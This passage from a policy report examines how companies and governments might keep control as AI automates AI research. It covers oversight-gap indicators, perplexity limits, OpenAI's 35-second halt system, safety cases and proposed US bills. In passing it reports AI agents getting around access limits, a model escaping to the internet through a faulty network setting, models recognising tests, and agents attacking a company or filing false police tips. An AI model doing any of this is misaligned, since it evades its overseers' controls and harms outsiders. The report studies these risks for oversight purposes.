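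Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, make the fullest case that people will keep control. They distinguish an AI system's intelligence from its power, meaning its ability to change things in the world. People decide how much power it has through the accounts, money and permissions they give it. Companies can also keep control without having a person approve each decision. They can limit a system's access to what its task needs, watch for unusual behaviour, audit samples of its work and install automatic stops, much as factories have long controlled machines stronger than any worker. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and keeping it under control.

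They also think firms will want this for commercial reasons, because a system its owner can't control makes too many expensive mistakes. The self-driving car industry offers some support. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars in October 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. In terms of the example of the two design companies, Cruise was a firm that a single fault could ruin.

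The 2010 crash also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about automatic stops, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that such stops may be more dependable than a tired reviewer. Their commercial argument works best where mistakes are visible and the company pays for them. It is weaker where the harm falls on others, appears years later, or consists of many small losses of influence that no customer would complain about. Gradual disempowerment consists largely of such harms, because each firm may keep its own AI under control while people as a whole lose influence. Limiting access is also harder with agents that can find ways around the limits, as OpenAI's did, though OpenAI had not used all the protections available to it.

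### Is it the plan?

The journalist Kelsey Piper argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic openly intend people to have a rapidly shrinking part in AI development, whereas most of these accounts treat the loss of human involvement as a side effect. She points to OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher, and to its statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. She expects this to lead to a laboratory where AI systems do the research and write the reports, and people try to understand them, but each new report arrives before a manager has finished the last.

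Piper is right about the direction. The companies' own targets and figures support her, and the companies describe automating their research as a goal. Her timing is less certain, because she calls this the plan for "next spring", but the OpenAI target she quotes is for a year after that.

The title of her article also goes further than the evidence in it. Neither company says that it wants to lose control. Both say that people will supervise the automated research, and in principle fewer people can supervise more work. The head of a large hospital relies on reports instead of watching operations, and can still close a ward. The head can trust the reports because other people wrote them, inspectors can check them independently, and a surgeon who sees something dangerous will usually speak up. In the laboratory Piper describes, the author of the report and the available inspectors might all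 be AI systems. At OpenAI in July, about 1,200 agents had the chance to speak up and none did, and the AI that helped to investigate them was unreliable.

Piper's charge is therefore strongest as a claim about order. The companies are reducing people's part in the work before showing that the remaining supervision would be enough. They might still show this in time, and they could slow down until they do. A change that two companies have announced is easier to influence than one arising from millions of separate choices by employers and customers, because a government or a board of directors knows whom to ask. Piper thinks the public would try to stop the companies if it understood what they intend.

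## What this implies for oversight

Governments could respond to the problem Piper describes by demanding more information, slowing the research down, or requiring evidence of safety before it continues. Chan and colleagues give governments three priorities: finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society to adapt to one. They want governments to prepare beforehand because progress during an explosion would be too fast for normal lawmaking.

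### Reporting on automated research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes indicators that would show how far a company has automated its research, even if it relies on models it has not released. Several track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much people achieve. Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes a week that need review, and staff review 800 of them. A year later the agents produce 4,000, and staff with better tools review 2,000. Staff now review 2.5 times as many changes, but unreviewed changes have risen from 200 to 2,000 a week.

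Some of the indicators are easy for a company to collect, such as the number of researchers, how it divides its compute, and what its agents have permission to do. Others take more effort, such as counting the times AI systems got around their controls, or rechecking old work to find what reviewers missed. No single indicator is reliable, so the paper recommends reading them together. For example, if a company uses AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while defects in its AI's work are also rising, someone should investigate.

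The same data would help with the mathematical models. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu had to guess part of this breakdown when they estimated whether chips would limit an intelligence explosion.

Existing laws don't require much of this. Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting either does not properly cover AI research inside companies or does not specify what to report, citing laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation*, describe three weaknesses: rules often leave unclear whether they cover systems used only inside a company, they check a system at one moment although it keeps changing, and regulators know much less than the companies do.

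Thresholds can also exclude important systems. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that. As training gets more efficient, a fixed compute threshold covers fewer of the most capable models.

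Reports can also come too late. An annual report filed in spring 2026 would have missed nearly all of the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led. The companies' main objection is that the figures could help competitors. For this reason, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, perhaps with the figures combined into totals for the whole industry. But an industry total could hide one company moving much faster than the rest, which is what a government would most want to know. A stronger option is to place auditors inside the companies, much as the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants.

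### A limit tied to a score

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring AI ability with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

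Suppose a model gives the word that comes next a chance of 1/2 the first time, 1/4 the second time and 1/8 the third. The geometric mean of these chances is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, which is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave chances of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of the perplexity, which (using natural logarithms) is 1.39 for the first model and 0.92 for the second.

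OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91, and the model that began producing major mathematical results at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further powerful abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. This uncertainty is the main argument for a limit of this kind. If nobody can predict which abilities the next improvement will bring, testing for known dangers is not enough, and companies should have their safeguards ready before they make that improvement.

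Pachocki wants companies to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading its written reasoning. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and oversight succeeds less often as the gap in ability widens. Both findings support this condition. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. Altman and Brockman's principle also concerns AI's ability relative to people, which perplexity doesn't measure.

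Kaplan (2026) replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and published Anthropic's own curve in return for OpenAI's. Kaplan's first objection is that perplexity covers only a model's initial training. The table uses figures from the reply, as reported by IT之家, with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as the measure of ability.

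| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

The second objection is that companies could easily manipulate the measure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that changes to training could worsen the score without weakening the model, so companies could evade the limit with almost no downside. For example, a model could be trained to always give half of its probability to a meaningless symbol. This would halve the probability it gives to every real word and add about 0.69 to its log-perplexity. A model at 0.70 would then score 1.39, much worse than GPT-3.5, but it would be just as useful because the company could ignore the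 symbol.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a similar example, a model that never produces the letter Z and therefore has infinite perplexity. They think auditors could detect crude tricks by reading the training code, or by briefly retraining the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Other cases would be harder to judge, such as a company switching to a different training method for good reasons and getting a worse score as a side effect.

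Kaplan's third objection is that limiting initial training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks and has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI. They worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that they could not yet use. If a company later broke the agreement, or someone stole the algorithms, years of postponed progress could arrive at once. They also think further training alone could plausibly turn companies' existing models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a perplexity limit would not prevent companies from automating AI research, which is what the limit most needs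 to slow.

Companies would also be hard to compare, because OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which competitors don't have. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief considers different companies' scores not directly comparable. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily assemble a shared test, so this looks like the easiest objection to answer. A perplexity limit would also have an advantage over a compute limit, which would miss gains from using compute more efficiently. Zvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who says much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains.

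### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

Kaplan would combine perplexity with measures of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research. Kaplan would also have companies wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successor.

Anthropic has begun a small version of this. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

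A wait of this kind sets a minimum for Ord's generation time. If every model has to wait 90 days before working on the next, no company can get through more than about four generations a year, however good its automated researchers are. By Ord's proof, growth can't become infinite in finite time as long as the wait applies. But progress could still be very fast if each generation were a large improvement, and older models could keep doing research during the wait. The 14-day wait would matter much less. It would lengthen a six-month cycle by about 8%.

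The wait exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. The blog Tech Trenches objects to this, and to Anthropic's announcement that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. No outsider saw the original date or can check the new one. The blog accepts that there was a real delay, because Anthropic also mentioned it in documents for investors, where false statements carry legal risk. A legal requirement would need auditors with access to the company's records of which models worked on what.

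Competition also weakens any voluntary limit. A company that waits while others don't is in the same position as the design firm that spent four days reviewing each one-day design. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the American government to support an international system for slowing AI development. OpenAI had earlier written in *ai progress and recommendations* that the whole field might need to slow down as it approached systems capable of recursive self-improvement.

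### Stopping work that has gone wrong

OpenAI has already paused some of its own work twice. In August 2026 it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. After the two weeks, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. On 20 September, a research model used a faulty network setting to get limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

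These pauses show that a leading company can stop for safety reasons even when it has competitors. Altman and Brockman say that the second pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position, and that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards.

Stopping one kind of work may also do less than it appears to. OpenAI found that other work took up about 85% of the compute freed by one of its restrictions. This is no problem if that work was safety testing, but it defeats much of the restriction's purpose if that work was improving models by another route.

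To make stopping faster, OpenAI built a system named Control Room, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job has an identity number, and before a model produces output for a job, the software that runs the model checks whether Control Room still allows it. Once a researcher or a monitoring program withdraws permission, the job stops getting output within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions instead of checking every request afresh. If Control Room breaks down, no job gets output, so a fault stops the work instead of leaving it unsupervised. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the rest of the job's code may keep running without the model.

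Like the safeguard that stopped trading in 2010, this doesn't rely on the cooperation of the program it stops or on someone reacting within seconds. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, an alert should go out within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light, and in serious cases staff should pause the work if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30. If both steps took the full time, the agents could keep running for an hour before the order, and the halt would add about 1% to that. The simulated mathematics conference collapsed in half an hour. Letting a monitoring program give the order would save most of the hour but stop more harmless work.

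The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers, so a company under pressure has a reason to cut back on it. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room or said how often it has used it.

### Evidence before a model moves on

A halt system deals with problems someone has noticed, while a safety case makes the company argue beforehand that the work is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines a safety case as a comprehensive, structured argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job that runs agents. It also reviews each model before staff use it for practical work and again before release, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra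 when it needed more time to meet its standards.

A safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't reach the internet, and cite the network's design and the results of attempted escapes as evidence. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. This evidence is useful but can't prove that no way out exists. OpenAI had been tightening its isolation since July, and a model still found a way through in September.

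Claims about how a model will behave are harder to support, because the model may recognise a test, as Astra often did. A safety case for such a model is stronger if it relies on isolation and monitoring rather than on good behaviour in tests. OpenAI calls proper safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power, since each new level of ability adds its own complexity. As agents take over more of the safety research, they will also write more of the evidence used in safety cases, so Bowkis and colleagues' warning about convincing but mistaken results would apply there too.

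Outside evaluators could reduce the problem of a company judging its own work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations access to models, code, training data and staff. Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests, and Goodfire will study models during training.

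This is far more access than someone testing a finished product gets. But OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed the terms with them, and METR's experience at Anthropic shows that a company can let evaluators see everything important and then keep much of it from the public. OpenAI links the agreements to commitments it made to the White House. The agreements also came soon after California sued the company over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents of "loss of control". An evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill may hesitate to publish something damaging, and a legal right of access would remove that dependence.

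### Proposals in Congress

Several American proposals would turn some of these measures into law. None had passed by 4 December 2026, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* and Reason's November article on the superintelligence ban.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A regulator that could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised proposal |
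| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against others, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar) | A ban on superintelligence and on systems with listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced AI development | Introduced in September 2026 |

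The first three would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in when the government would get involved. Approval before release would come after a company had used a model for its own research, possibly for months, so it would do little about an acceleration inside the company. Evaluators working there could see an acceleration as it happened. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it this month, they would begin in mid-2028, after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher.

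The proposed ban on superintelligence has to define something that doesn't exist yet. If its list of precursor traits is too broad, it could outlaw existing systems, which is the objection in the title of Reason's article. Casar has also called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. If that ban covered any use of AI to make better AI, it would outlaw the way the leading companies now work, but if it covered only fully autonomous development, a company could automate everything except one person's final approval.

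Amodei also wants legislation with five elements as a minimum, and opposes a federal law that would broadly override the states. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei asserts without argument that careful management can make the risks very small; thezvi considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. On that view, a law based on the best current practice would still allow the dangerous part to go ahead.

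### The case against strong limits

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Chan and colleagues write that an explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. If a new treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, delaying it by six months would mean 50,000 more deaths. This is a strong objection to a general halt but a weaker one to a limit on automating AI research, since scientists could keep using existing systems. Governments could also use tax incentives, prizes and grants of compute to steer AI towards neglected diseases.

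Governments could abuse the power to slow AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly written rule might let a government hold back every company except its favourite. Refusing to regulate doesn't avoid the problem, because an unrestrained intelligence explosion could also concentrate power in whoever controlled the leading system. Published criteria and a right of appeal to the courts would make favouritism harder but would slow decisions that might be urgent.

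If American AI companies slowed down, Chinese ones would probably not overtake them, though many people fear they would. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the American ones. They learn from American models' outputs, copy methods that others have already tested, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese ones would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

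If this is right, the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China. But the estimates may not hold for a long slowdown, because Chinese companies could learn to make progress without American companies to follow. Holding back releases protects the American lead best, but it doesn't slow research inside American companies.

A stricter plan would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips to check compliance, and bans research leading towards superintelligence. Chips are easier to track than ideas, but an acceleration that came from better software would need few new chips, so inspectors would also have to know what companies were doing with the chips they already had. Chan and colleagues suggest smaller steps that could come first, such as sharing incident reports and funding research into ways to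 verify compliance with an agreement.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to limits on who can build advanced AI. They want society to get better at withstanding harm, whatever its source, for example by fixing vulnerable software and protecting people who report problems. They doubt that governments could stop AI from spreading, and think that confining it to a few companies would create single points of failure. Resilience works best where AI helps defenders as much as attackers, as it may in cybersecurity. Chan and colleagues point out that biology is different. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas someone has to manufacture and deliver every dose of a vaccine. Resilience also offers less protection against gradual disempowerment, in which there may be no attack or accident to recover from.

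### What is worth doing at any speed

People who think an intelligence explosion is unlikely still have reasons to support many of these measures. An agent that attacks another company or sends the police a false tip does harm no matter how fast AI is progressing. Incident reports, isolated test environments, halt systems and independent evaluation would therefore be useful in a slow transition too, and so would stockpiles of medicines and better defences against cyberattacks.

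Slow progress makes it especially important that people keep the skills to do the work themselves. A halt system is little use to a hospital that can no longer run without AI, and the study of Polish doctors suggests that skills could begin to fade within months. Regular practice without AI would help, and employers could check how well staff perform when the system is off. Chan, Padarath and colleagues' indicator of how researchers spend their time would give an AI company similar warning.

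Limits on perplexity, long waits between generations and bans on recursive self-improvement are harder to justify if an intelligence explosion is unlikely. They mainly give people more time, which matters a great deal if years of progress are about to happen in months. If the current acceleration would fade anyway, they would delay the benefits of AI and add little protection.

A government that is unsure can prepare such limits without imposing them. It could develop ways to check compliance, agree with data centres how to pause particular research jobs, and practise its response in war games. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures like these now and activating them as evidence emerges. In the worked example with r = 1.39, research reached ten times its starting pace after about 17 months, so a regulator receiving quarterly reports would have had five chances to act in that time.

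A standby limit also needs a trigger that people can recognise. If a law applied once AI research had doubled in speed, Anthropic and the regulator could already disagree in good faith about whether the limit was in force, because METR's range for the company extends well above and below a doubling. A trigger based on something the company can count, such as the share of research compute that its agents use, would leave less room for dispute. But it would measure the acceleration less directly, and a company could stay below it by classifying some of that compute differently.
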